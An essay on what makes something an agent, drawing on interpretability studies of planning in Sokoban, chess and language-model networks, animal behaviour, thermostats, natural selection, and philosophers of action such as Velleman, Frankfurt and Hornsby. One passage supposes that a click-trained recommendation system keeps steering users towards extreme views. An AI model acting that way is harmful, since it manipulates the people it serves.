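A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, a poem begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completes the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. It could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, internal features that stand for possible rhyming words are often active at the line break, before it has written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one word and strengthened the feature for another at the line break, the second line ended differently. The same change at other points had no effect.

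A model could represent the rhyme in advance without using it to write the words in between. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) therefore sets a stricter test: the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. When writing couplets, the models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

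Model size seems to matter for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), strengthening a rhyme feature changed the words before the rhyme in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion it changed them no more than random variation did. *What's the plan?* (2026) also reports that a 9-billion-parameter model writes the line differently when researchers steer it towards another rhyme. It proposes a way to check whether the middle of a line prepares for its end. The researchers delete the first line and the final word, then ask the model to fill in the word again. If it still picks a word with the right rhyme, the rest of the line must have been leading to that rhyme.

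*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports the most thorough negative result so far, from a search for the planning site in smaller open models over 8,640 lines of verse. Altering the activity at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, even with a method that doesn't depend on finding the right features. These models choose the rhyme when they write it. The paper suggests that planning may begin at some size between 2.6 billion parameters and that of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also notes that the original study found features for planned words in only about half of its poems.

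Even where planning occurs, the rhyme experiments are weaker evidence of deliberation than the Sokoban ones. Lindsey and colleagues found several candidate words active at once, and changing them changed the line. But the model may choose "rabbit" just because the first line mentions a carrot, without predicting how a line ending in "habit" would turn out. None of the rhyme experiments shows the model comparing the lines that its candidate words would lead to.

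Some language models compare plans in readable text. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that writes out a plan for a puzzle and its imagined result before acting. Its first training taught it either to write one plan or always to write two and choose between them. After further training by trial and error, it almost entirely stopped writing two plans by default. It now writes a second plan only after judging that the first would fail, and sometimes goes on to a third. Like the taxi that takes the first adequate route, it selects a plan by its predicted effects without looking for the best one.

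### How local is the deliberating part?

The table applies the same standard to each system.

| System | Represents the futures of several options | Compares them | Altering the representation changes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat at a lever | At least one | Unclear | Yes, through the value of the food |
| Rat at a junction | Yes | Unclear | Unknown from recordings |
| Person in the two-step task | Probably, judging by choices | Probably, judging by choices | Unknown |
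| Chess network | Yes, in some positions | Yes, through competing scores | Yes, but later layers can override it |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, through competing paths | Yes |
| Language model writing couplets | Several rhyming words, in a large model | Unclear | Yes, in larger models |

The Sokoban network has the best claim to contain a deliberating part. The candidate part takes up 59 of the network's 96 channels, spread over every layer and every square of the board. The channels that store the plan also help extend and prune it, so no separate planner passes finished plans to the rest of the network. Only the last step, picking the next move from the plan, is confined to a small group of eight channels. About 99% of the time, altering the right ones makes the network take the action the experimenter chose. But these eight channels only pass on the result of the planning and don't contain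 the alternatives.

Similarly, a single connection in the chess network can carry crucial information, but the predictions it carries come from many other components. Cruz also found that the important attention heads vary with the type of position, and that some matter more when checkmate is near. In people, the striatal signal reflects both planning and repetition. No single component of these systems represents the options, predicts their effects and compares them, so if any of the systems contains a deliberating part, that part has to be identified by what several components do together.

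## Telling agents from thermostats, evolution and rocks

Rats and trained networks are hard cases partly because nobody fully understands how they work. But people also disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, even though its workings are simple. In an old-fashioned one, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch.

The table applies the deliberative account to eight cases. The last column uses Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

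| Case | Are there alternatives? | Does anything predict their effects? | Does behaviour adapt if the effects change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Two settings, which it doesn't compare | No | No |
| Thermostat together with its designers | Yes, the possible designs | Yes, the designers do | Yes, if the designers know |
| Learned policy, then frozen | In some networks | In some networks | Usually not |
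| Training process | Yes, the actions it tries | Not usually | Yes, with more training |
| Natural selection | Yes, as living variants | No | Yes, over generations |
| Swimming bacterium | Swim on or turn | No | Not in its lifetime |
| Firm setting a price | Yes | Yes, if its managers forecast sales | Yes, if its managers find out |

The rock fails every test and a firm with competent managers passes them all, but the results for cases in between often conflict. One such case is a frozen policy, which a network has learned by trial and error and can no longer change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it usually isn't an agent, because it won't change if its actions start to have different effects. If someone swapped the "left" and "right" controls in Sokoban, a frozen network would probably keep pressing the wrong one. But it would still compare routes on every new level, so on the deliberative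 account it would be an agent with a mistaken model, like the woman who read yesterday's forecast.

Frozen policies generally don't adapt, but some can. A network with a memory may detect during a game that the controls have changed, and a frozen language model can adapt to a new rule that a user describes.

### Counting the designers in

The thermostat described earlier turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 18, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat never turns it off. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent.

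But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat a frozen policy and its training process the same way. They suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

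If we count the creation process, some rocks adapt too. Suppose a plumber picked a rock to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, she would have picked a bigger rock, so the rock and the plumber together adapt. The same is true of any tool and the person who made or chose it. Counting the creation process therefore separates things that someone chose for their effects from things that nobody chose, but it doesn't separate thermostats from rocks like this one.

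That is still a real difference. On the deliberative account, the choosing happened when the designers compared possible rules and selected "on at 18, off at 21". The thermostat carries out their choice, just as the woman's card shows her on Tuesday what she decided on Sunday. The designers' comparison explains why the thermostat has this rule, but nothing compared "on" with "off" when the heating came on at three this morning.

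The account needs this restriction anyway, because without it anything that contains a deliberating part would count as an agent. A bus full of passengers contains dozens of deliberating parts, but only the driver's comparisons steer it. If he faints, the bus stops being an agent, even though the passengers are still deliberating.

It also matters when the effects change. If someone alters the heater tonight and the designers retired years ago, nobody will redesign the thermostat. But the designers would have built it differently if heaters had always cooled rooms. What they would have done helps explain what the thermostat is for, but doesn't help predict what it will do tomorrow. Kenton and colleagues are mostly interested in what a system is for. A recommendation system that learned to get clicks may still steer its users towards extreme views after its training has ended.

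In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) point out that modern thermostats use algorithms to predict the temperature. They think most people would still deny that a thermostat is a true agent, because it merely reacts and can't evaluate alternatives. That is right about the metal strip, but it wouldn't be right about a thermostat that learned how the house responds to heating, simulated the next hour with the heater on and with it off, and picked whichever kept the room closer to 20 degrees. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, this thermostat would learn that and leave the heater off. It meets every requirement of the deliberative account, so a defender of the account has to accept that it is an agent, though one with very few options and only one goal.

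### Selection by past consequences

Natural selection adapts to changed effects without predicting anything. In 1981 the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that the same kind of process, "selection by consequences", explains the evolution of species, the behaviour that individuals learn and the practices of cultures. In each case variants arise, and some persist because of effects they have already had. For example, a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought food before. Skinner thought this made it unnecessary to explain behaviour by purposes.

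The peppered moth is a standard biological example. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened the trees around Manchester. Dark moths were harder for birds to see and largely replaced pale ones. Pale moths became common again after the air grew cleaner in the second half of the twentieth century.

In a simplified model, every moth's offspring have its colour, and dark moths leave 1.5 times as many offspring as pale ones. The ratio of dark to pale moths then grows by a factor of 1.5 in each generation:

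ratio after t generations = starting ratio × 1.5ᵗ.

If 1% of the moths are dark at the start, the ratio of dark to pale moths is 1/99, and it takes 23 generations for dark moths to pass 99%. Suppose the trees then turned pale overnight and the advantage reversed. The next morning, 99% of the moths would still be dark, and it would take another 23 generations to undo the change.

The moths change colour as if someone had predicted which colour would hide them and chosen it. This happens because this year's birds and trees are much like last year's, so whatever saved moths last year will probably save them this year. As long as traits keep having the same effects, selection by past consequences can produce the traits that a chooser with accurate predictions would pick.

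Natural selection stops resembling foresight when the effects of a behaviour change. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was over the sea. On a beach lined with hotels, many crawl inland. Natural selection might eventually correct this, but only after many turtles have died, whereas a person who knew about the hotels could go the right way the first time.

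Foresight also lets someone accept a loss now for a gain later, as when a farmer plants an orchard that won't bear fruit for years. Under natural selection, a variant that leaves fewer offspring in this generation becomes rarer, even if its descendants would eventually have done better than the others.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This covers both evolved and designed things. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the metal strip is in the thermostat because it closes the switch. But the heart is there because earlier hearts succeeded in pumping blood, while the strip is there because a designer predicted what it would do, so knowing that something has a function doesn't tell us whether anyone foresaw its effects.

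Wright's analysis also seems to cover things with no function. In an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, a stick floats down a stream, brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash is a consequence of its being there. But the stick doesn't have the function of creating a backwash. It also has no competing variants, so the fact that something persists because of its own effects isn't enough for selection.

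Skinner's explanation works well for habits, but less well for the rats that pressed the lever less after they came to dislike their pellets. A follower of Skinner could appeal to a longer history of learning, though it is hard to see how that history could have this result without giving the rat something that functions as a prediction.

Much of machine learning also works by selection on past consequences. A simple trial-and-error learner tries various actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. Gradient descent is a little closer to foresight, because it calculates the effect of a small change before making it. But it usually does so from examples the network has already processed, and it produces only one candidate change at each step. A training process therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test, but it meets the deliberative account's requirements only if it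 includes a model that predicts the results of different actions.

### A firm that forecasts and a firm that survives

Firms show how hard it can be to tell prediction from selection. Suppose two firms make mugs for £10 each, and each firm sells 100 − 2P mugs a day at a price of £P. The daily profit is

(P − 10)(100 − 2P),

which is highest when P is £30. The manager of the first firm does this calculation and charges £30. The owner of the second charges three times what a mug costs to make, because her father always did, and this also comes to £30.

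Customers then become more sensitive to price, and sales fall to 100 − 4P. The best price is now £17.50. The first manager notices the change and lowers his price. The second owner keeps charging £30, sells nothing and goes bankrupt.

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets can eliminate unprofitable firms in this way until the survivors look like profit-maximisers, even if none of them tried to maximise profit. An economist who looked only at the survivors' prices couldn't tell whether their managers had predicted anything. The industry adapts either way, but on the deliberative account a firm is an agent only if people or systems within it compare prices by their likely results and the firm acts on the comparison.

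### Bacteria, cats and competing goals

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the current level of certain chemicals with the level a few seconds earlier. If an attractive chemical is increasing, it swims longer before tumbling, so it gradually drifts towards the source.

The bacterium only reacts to what has already happened, even though its swimming looks purposeful. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use and ignores others that it can feed on. The chemical itself attracts the bacterium, not the benefit of reaching it. If a chemical stopped leading to food, an individual bacterium would keep swimming towards it, though its descendants might evolve not to.

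In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, the philosopher Desmond argues that goal-directed behaviour in general is poor evidence of agency. He discusses the biologist Ernst Mayr's remark that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it has been "programmed" to. Desmond writes an organism's behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything it senses. If natural selection has shaped f into commands of the form "in this situation, do that", selection has in effect fixed the organism's response to each situation in advance. Calling such an organism, or a robot lawnmower, an agent explains nothing more about its behaviour.

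Desmond proposes that agency is instead the capacity to deliberate, which he defines as weighing *several* goals and settling on a combination of them. An organism does this when its inherited goals don't determine what to do. He compares it to symmetry breaking in physics, because the organism itself tips the balance between courses of action. His examples are choosing a mate and the bacterium's swimming.

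The deliberative account requires a different kind of deliberation. A chess program whose only goal is to win wouldn't count for Desmond, although it compares moves by their predicted results. Symmetry breaking, by contrast, doesn't require predictions, since a pencil balanced on its point breaks a symmetry when it falls. If walking and the bus are both worth −1 to the woman, she can toss a coin to decide. The coin breaks the tie, but she deliberated earlier, when she compared the two options.

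Desmond gives two reasons for thinking that natural selection can't determine everything in advance. One depends on a proof that certain decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable. He infers that no set of commands could fully determine how an organism should respond to what it senses. But the proof shows only that no program can solve every problem of this kind when there is no time limit. An organism doesn't need to solve them all, and even a simple program can act tolerably well on incomplete information.

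His other reason is more convincing. Organisms sometimes respond well to situations that none of their ancestors faced. Selection can't have shaped those particular responses, but it can have shaped a general ability to predict and compare. The programmers of a robot taxi built a system that chooses routes, so when it takes a road that opened after they finished their work, the system chose that route and they didn't. Similarly, the woman's choice of the bus is her own even though evolution produced the brain that made it. A process that creates a deliberator needn't make the deliberator's choices, which limits how far it makes sense to include the creation process.

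The opposite worry is that the deliberative account is too strict. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a cat stalking a pigeon when a large dog appears. The cat retreats, lies in the sun and watches until the dog moves away. O'Brien supposes that the cat can't recognise that she has more than one option, and that her fear of the dog simply replaces her interest in the pigeon. The cat is still more flexible than a bee that keeps trying to fly to nectar behind a barrier. O'Brien favours a category of intentional agents that includes this cat, children and adults.

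On the deliberative account, the imagined cat isn't an agent, because she never compares two courses of action. A defender could point out that real cats may well do so, since even rats seem to represent both arms of a maze. But if a cat did work as O'Brien imagines, it would be more natural to say that she acts without deliberating than that she doesn't act at all. The account is more plausible here as a description of one important kind of agency than as a definition of agency.

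### Could a rock deliberate?

Under the looser scheme of proposing, promoting and acting, a rock counts as a deliberator with one option. This isn't a problem for the deliberative account, which requires at least two options. A more serious objection assumes that the rock has as many options as the account requires.

The objection comes from an argument that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made about computers. A rock's atoms are always moving, so it passes through a long series of slightly different physical states. We can let its state at 9.00 stand for "walking is worth −3", its state at 9.01 for "the bus is worth −1" and its state at 9.02 for "take the bus". Under this description, the rock has gone through the woman's deliberation. Under a different description, the same states could stand for a game of chess.

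The usual reply is that the description fits only what actually happened. If the chance of rain had been 0.3 instead of 0.8, the woman would have valued walking at +2 and walked, but the rock's state at 9.02 didn't depend on the forecast. A system deliberates only if it would have reached a different result had its predictions been different.

In 1996 David Chalmers showed that this requirement needs strengthening. An object with only a clock and a dial could meet it for any program that takes no further input once it has started. Each position of the dial stands for a different starting point, and the clock shows how many steps have passed, so we can match each combination to the state the program would have reached. Chalmers therefore also requires separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the computation and to interact in the same way.

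The woman meets this stronger requirement if one thing in her brain represents the value of walking and another represents the value of the bus. We could then change her choice by altering the first and leaving the second as it was. The rock has no such parts to alter. Bush and colleagues did this kind of experiment on the Sokoban network. When they altered its plan along one route, it took the other.

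### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* would calculate the motion of its electrons. An observer taking the *design stance* would work through its program. An observer taking the *intentional stance* would assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what it should do. The last method is much easier than the other two, and Dennett thinks this justifies treating the computer as an agent.

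A rock doesn't qualify. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could describe as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that without it. A thermostat qualifies as one of the simplest cases, and Dennett sees no sharp line between thermostats and people.

Dennett thinks the patterns that make the predictions work are there whether or not anyone notices them, so agency isn't just in the mind of the observer. He also doesn't require anything inside the system to represent the reasons for its behaviour. A tree has a reason to grow towards the light, and Dennett calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*, because natural selection can respond to them without anyone having thought of them.

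For Dennett, a tree and a gardener can both do things for reasons, though only the gardener has thought about hers. This difference is crucial for the deliberative account, and it also affects predictions. If we treat newly hatched turtles as wanting to reach the sea, we will usually predict their movements correctly, but we will be wrong on a beach where hotel lights draw them inland. Dennett could reply that an observer should switch to the design stance when the intentional stance fails. But to know *in advance* that it will fail, she has to know that the turtles follow the light without predicting where it leads.

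### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and his colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. In a "device" explanation, the system follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. In an "agent" explanation, the system has a goal and usually acts well to achieve it. Simpler explanations start with a higher probability, and the observer updates the probabilities as she watches.

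Suppose a mouse makes 100 left-or-right choices in a maze. It starts from many places and always reaches the same square. If no simple rule such as "keep left" fits its choices, listing them takes 100 bits. Picking out one of 64 squares as the goal takes 6 bits, and describing how to plan a route might take another 40. Describing the choices by their goal therefore saves 54 bits, which makes that description more probable than the list by a factor of 2⁵⁴.

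Kenton and colleagues say that the measure fails for very simple behaviour and that it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, but these criticisms seem to conflict. A rock that stays where it is behaves at least as simply as a mouse that always turns right, so a goal can't shorten the description of the rock either.

The second criticism works better for complicated objects. Concrete that sets inside an old pipe has thousands of tiny bumps and hollows, and "the shape that blocks this pipe" describes them all briefly. Like the marble that rolled towards the cheese, the concrete still isn't an agent, because it would have taken the same shape even if blocking the pipe made no difference to the flow of water.

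*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also starts from Dennett's idea, but gives a score instead of a probability. The score is the amount by which a goal improves an observer's predictions compared with random guessing. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model of a mouse that wants cheese also gives this a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is

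0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

An observer who guesses averages ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

The score doesn't change if we double the value of the cheese, and it is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. With n options in a single decision, the highest possible score is ln n. A rock has only one option, so it scores ln 1 = 0 however we describe its goal.

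A reliable thermostat does much better, getting the maximum score when the only right choices are to turn the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one. If someone then alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat reliably makes the wrong choice but still gets the maximum score, as does a mouse that always avoids the cheese. The score therefore measures how closely behaviour is tied to a goal, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test shows whether the behaviour would change if its effects did.

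When the observer doesn't know a system's goal, she can search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts its behavior. But if the set includes the goal of doing exactly what the system does, any system with at least two options and a fixed rule gets the maximum score. She therefore has to decide which goals to allow before the score is informative.

### Does the verdict depend on the describer?

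Abel and colleagues argue that choices like this are unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency and claim that an observer can apply each one only relative to a frame.

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what he is doing with it, the stick could be part of him or part of his surroundings.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its movement, while a bird flapping its wings is. But a causal test for this depends on which variables the observer includes.
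- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs some principle for dismissing goals like this.
- **Adaptation.** A policy responds to different inputs with different outputs, so in one sense it adapts. But it always responds to the same input in the same way, so in another sense it is fixed.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and conclude that agency itself depends on the frame. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

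That doesn't follow. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but once we have chosen one, it is a matter of fact. The same goes for whether the mouse adapts when the cheese moves. There is also no contradiction if the thermostat fails a test that the thermostat and its designers pass together, because these are two different systems.

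An observer can test any frame by adding detail and checking whether the verdict on agency changes, so not every choice of frame is arbitrary. The footpath across the field, for example, looks like an agent only until we add the walkers to the model. More detail may not settle whether Bohr's stick is part of the person, but that question is about where the agent ends, not whether there is one.

Kagan and colleagues try to avoid frames by proposing a condition that any agent must meet, based on how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes:

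1. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory.
2. A Class II system has a memory, but the rule by which it transforms its input is fixed.
3. A Class III system changes the rule itself in response to its own past activity.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. For a Class III system, they write

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

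where I is the input, R is the output, T is the current rule, ε is random noise and G determines how the rule changes.

Kagan and colleagues' main example of a Class I system is a thermostat. But a thermostat that turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21 has a simple memory. At 19 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 18 or at 21. Kagan and colleagues also list one kind of on-off thermostat under Class II. Their simulated thermostat lacks this memory only because it follows a timetable, whatever its input.

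The condition is also easy to meet. Their example of a Class III system is an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity, much as some sensory cells do. The component has no options and predicts nothing. This doesn't refute the condition, which is only supposed to be necessary. But on the deliberative account, a chess program that searches possible moves by a fixed rule is a counterexample, because it belongs in Class II even though it compares moves by their predicted results and plays the best one.

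More seriously, the difference between Class II and Class III depends on how we describe the system. In the equations above, G never changes. If we treat T as part of the system's memory instead of as its rule, the system has a changing memory and a fixed rule for using and updating it, which puts it in Class II. Abel and colleagues raise the same problem about adaptation. This problem affects the deliberative account less, because changing the predicted result of one move can still make the chess program play another, however we divide the program into rules and memory.

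## Whether a deliberating part can be the agent

Some of the Sokoban network's channels store its plan, but it would be odd to say that the channels push the boxes. Similarly, something in the woman's brain may compare walking with taking the bus, but she is the one who gets on the bus. The deliberative account has to explain how a comparison inside her can amount to her choosing.

### A quarrel that nobody chose

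In 1992 David Velleman objected that the standard causal theory of action leaves out the person who acts. The theory explains a movement by the beliefs and desires that cause it, and he thought this described events inside someone while she does nothing. He thought an agent forms an intention in light of her reasons and then carries it out.

*The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* retells his main example with Mary as the character. She meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but his remarks annoy her, her replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later she realises that grievances had built up over weeks and hardened into a decision to end the friendship. Her desires caused the decision, which caused the sharp words, without anything unusual in between. Yet she can still feel that her resentment was speaking, rather than she herself.

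Philosophers call this the problem of the *disappearing agent*. Velleman accepts that an agent's contribution consists of mental states and events, but he thinks the standard theory leaves out the important ones.

A deliberating part can apparently produce Mary's action without her participation, just as beliefs and desires can. The deliberative account seems to handle her original case well, since she never compared losing her friend with keeping him, and so no deliberating part selected her words. But suppose some part of her had worked out, without her noticing, that a quarrel was the least painful way to end the friendship, and had selected the sharp words for that reason. This would meet all the account's requirements, and she might still say that she hadn't chosen to quarrel.

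### Which state could stand in for the agent?

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but wishes that this desire didn't move him. When he gives in, he is like a bystander to his own behaviour. A second addict is happy with his addiction and wants the desire to move him. Frankfurt says the second addict *identifies* with his desire.

Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and a person can feel detached from it too. Adding a third desire about the second raises the same problem. Watson appealed to a person's values instead, but Velleman thinks people can be alienated from those as well. For example, someone might find that she still judges herself by her parents' standards and wish that she didn't.

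Velleman therefore looked for a state that a person can't step back from while remaining an agent. When she steps back from a motive, she asks whether it gives her a good reason to act. His candidate is the desire that drives this questioning, *the desire to act in accordance with reasons*. She can question that desire too, but only by asking whether she has a reason to keep it, and that same desire drives the question. It can also do what we expect of an agent choosing between motives, by adding its force to the one that offers the better reasons.

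But this seems to require two different desires. Someone who eats a third slice of cake against her better judgement has a reason to eat it, though not the best reason. She needs the desire to act for *some* reason in order to be an agent, but that desire doesn't favour stopping over eating. The desire to act for the *best* reason does favour stopping, but she can lose it for an evening and still be the agent who eats the cake.

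Michael Bratman bases his account on plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now widely thought that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. If the woman decides tonight to walk tomorrow, she normally stops weighing her options and arranges the rest of her morning around the walk. Bratman adds that people have policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons when they deliberate. If Mary had a policy of giving no weight to resentment, that would explain why she didn't fully govern what she said.

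In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) doubts that ordinary people have such policies. A considerate person doesn't usually act on a policy about how to weigh other people's feelings. Even if she has one, she is also self-determined when it isn't operating.

Michael Smith thinks the agent plays her part when she exercises a capacity for instrumental rationality, roughly the capacity to combine her desires with her beliefs about how to satisfy them. *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* replies that a person can do this without fully participating in what she does, as Mary did when she made remarks well suited to ending the friendship.

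Of these proposals, Smith's is the closest to the deliberative account. Both rely on a capacity instead of a special desire, so the same objection applies to both. Hornsby's other paper on the subject, *Agency and Alienation*, offers a good answer by treating full participation as an ideal that people approach to different degrees. A person can fall short in self-control or self-knowledge and still be the one who acts. Mary's friend would be right to blame her for what she said, even if Mary didn't recognise her motives at the time.

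### The climber who lets go

Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes he could do this by loosening his grip. This desire and belief make him so nervous that his grip loosens. They have caused the movement they would justify, but he hasn't let go intentionally. Such *deviant causal chains* are why the standard theory says that beliefs and desires must cause an action "in the right way".

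The deliberative account excludes Davidson's climber because he never selected letting go. His fear would have loosened his grip even if he had compared his options and decided to hold on. The woman in the burning house may be just as frightened, but her fear makes her go to the window if she sees that the stairs lead into the fire.

In *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, Wallace explains the climber differently. He says that fear is often insensitive to most of a person's psychology, and that the causes of fearful behaviour are usually too simple for the person to count as its agent. This seems to exclude too much. The woman's escape may have a very simple cause, but she still acts, because her fear responds to where each route leads.

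A nervous assassin is harder to exclude. He compares firing with waiting and decides to fire. The decision unnerves him, so his finger twitches and the gun goes off. If he had decided to wait, he would have stayed calm and the gun wouldn't have fired. The shot therefore depends on his comparison, though he didn't fire intentionally. The criterion "selects actions by their predicted effects" doesn't exclude this case unless we also specify how the selection must lead to the movement.

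We could require the details of the movement to depend on which option the assassin selected. If a calm assassin had decided to fire twice, or to wait until his target reached the door, he would have done so. The nervous one would have twitched the same way whatever the details of his decision.

The account may also have to require that a person's selection reach her body without depending on someone else's selection. Hornsby mentions a neuroscientist who intervenes between a person's trying to raise her arm and the arm's going up. Suppose he always produces exactly the movement she was trying to make. If he simply relays her attempts, we could think of him as an artificial nerve and say that she raises her arm. But if he decides each time whether to go along with her, his deliberation comes between her choice and the movement. Similarly, a passenger who asks a driver to stop selects only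 the request, because the driver selects the braking.

With these two additions, the account handles all of these cases. It leaves open exactly how closely a movement must match the selected option, and some cases will be borderline, such as a beginner's attempt at a tennis serve.

Hornsby herself answers that a person raises her arm intentionally when, by trying to raise it, she exercises her capacity to do so, and her arm goes up because she tries. The neuroscientist pre-empts that capacity. Hornsby admits that her account is circular as an analysis, since it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise it, but she isn't trying to reduce agency to anything else.

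Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up causal theories and starting from Frankfurt's idea of *guidance*. In Frankfurt's example, a car coasts downhill while the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, leaves the controls alone. Gravity moves the car, but the driver guides it because he is ready to intervene. The deliberative account can cover this case if the driver compares braking with letting the car roll, because he then selects letting it roll.

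### Why an inner part can't be the agent

Hornsby thinks Velleman was wrong to search for a state that plays the role of the agent. On her view, human beings are agents, and no combination of states and events inside them adds up to someone's doing something. She says such a state would be "too little too late". It would be too little because whole people act, and too late because a person is already involved in the history that leads to her action.

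One of Hornsby's arguments concerns things people do without moving. A woman who doesn't want to be disturbed lets the phone ring. She does this intentionally, but Hornsby argues that there is no event that is her letting it ring. Similarly, someone who wants revenge on a producer might spoil a show by putting a sleeping tablet in the star's drink or by failing to turn up. In both cases, it would be true that she spoiled the show because she wanted revenge. Hornsby concludes that we explain why a person did something, not why an event occurred.

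Omissions are awkward for a theory that identifies actions with bodily movements, but less so for the deliberative account. In the sprinkler model, Mr Jones's decision not to water is the value 0 of a variable, and it can depend on his predictions as much as the decision to water does.

Another argument starts from David Hume's observation that a person who moves an arm first affects nerves, muscles and "animal spirits", and the arm moves only at the end of the chain. Hume concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, only the animal spirits, which nobody intends to move. Hornsby thinks Hume reached this absurd result because he left out the human being. She imagines Jane, who learns all about nerve signals from an account that never mentions an organism. Jane could explain how an arm rises, but she wouldn't find anyone who raises it.

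Hume's problem would also arise if the deliberating part were the agent. It acts directly only by sending signals to other parts of the brain. But it compares walking to campus with taking the bus, and these are options for the woman, since no part of a brain can walk or catch a bus.

Hornsby's arguments don't show that the woman could be an agent without such a part. Eyes don't see, but people see by means of them. Similarly, the woman could be an agent because she *contains* a part that deliberates. Hornsby would say that this doesn't explain what it is for someone to act. But the account needs only the weaker claim that containing the part makes her able to act.

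"Contains" is too broad on its own, since it would make a bus an agent whenever its driver steered it. One way to narrow it is to use the self-model. The driver compares braking and swerving as things *he* can do with the pedals and the wheel, so he is the agent and the bus is something he moves. His self-model could be mistaken, so his movements must also depend on what he selects.

### Agent-causation and the whole animal

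Some defenders of agent-causation, such as Richard Taylor, say that an agent causes her own actions. Hornsby rejects this way of putting it and says that agents cause the *effects* of their actions. When a driver slams on the brakes and the car stops, the driver causes the car to stop. Her slamming on the brakes is her causing the car to stop, not a further event that she has to bring about first. Agents therefore don't have to intervene in a chain of events from outside.

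Helen Steward holds that to act is to settle something that was open until then, and that the whole animal does the settling. When a cat turns back, the cat determines what its muscles and neurons do. The laws of nature govern its parts, but on Steward's view those laws leave more than one outcome open, and the animal's organisation as a whole allows it to settle which one occurs. Explaining this settling by mental states that cause movements would be circular, because a chain of causes counts as the animal's settling something only if the animal already controls it.

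The neuroscientist Roger Sperry's example of a rolling wheel shows that a whole can affect its parts. Each molecule follows the path it does because the wheel is rolling. But a wheel isn't an agent, and its molecules obey laws that could fix everything about how it rolls. Steward therefore needs to say how an animal affects its parts differently. On the deliberative account, the difference is that the animal's movements depend on its predictions. Steward can't accept this as the whole answer, since it could be true in a deterministic world. Whether neurons leave some outcomes open is a question for physics and neuroscience.

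### Can the woman and her mental states both be causes?

In *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, Himmelreich gives the example of someone reaching for a cup. We could say that she caused the cup to be in her hand, or that her wanting it did, or that the firing of her neurons did. These claims conflict only if a cause of one kind excludes causes of the other kinds. Alvin Goldman denied in 1970 that it does, and Himmelreich points out that philosophers of mind have developed several replies to the same problem about wants and neurons.

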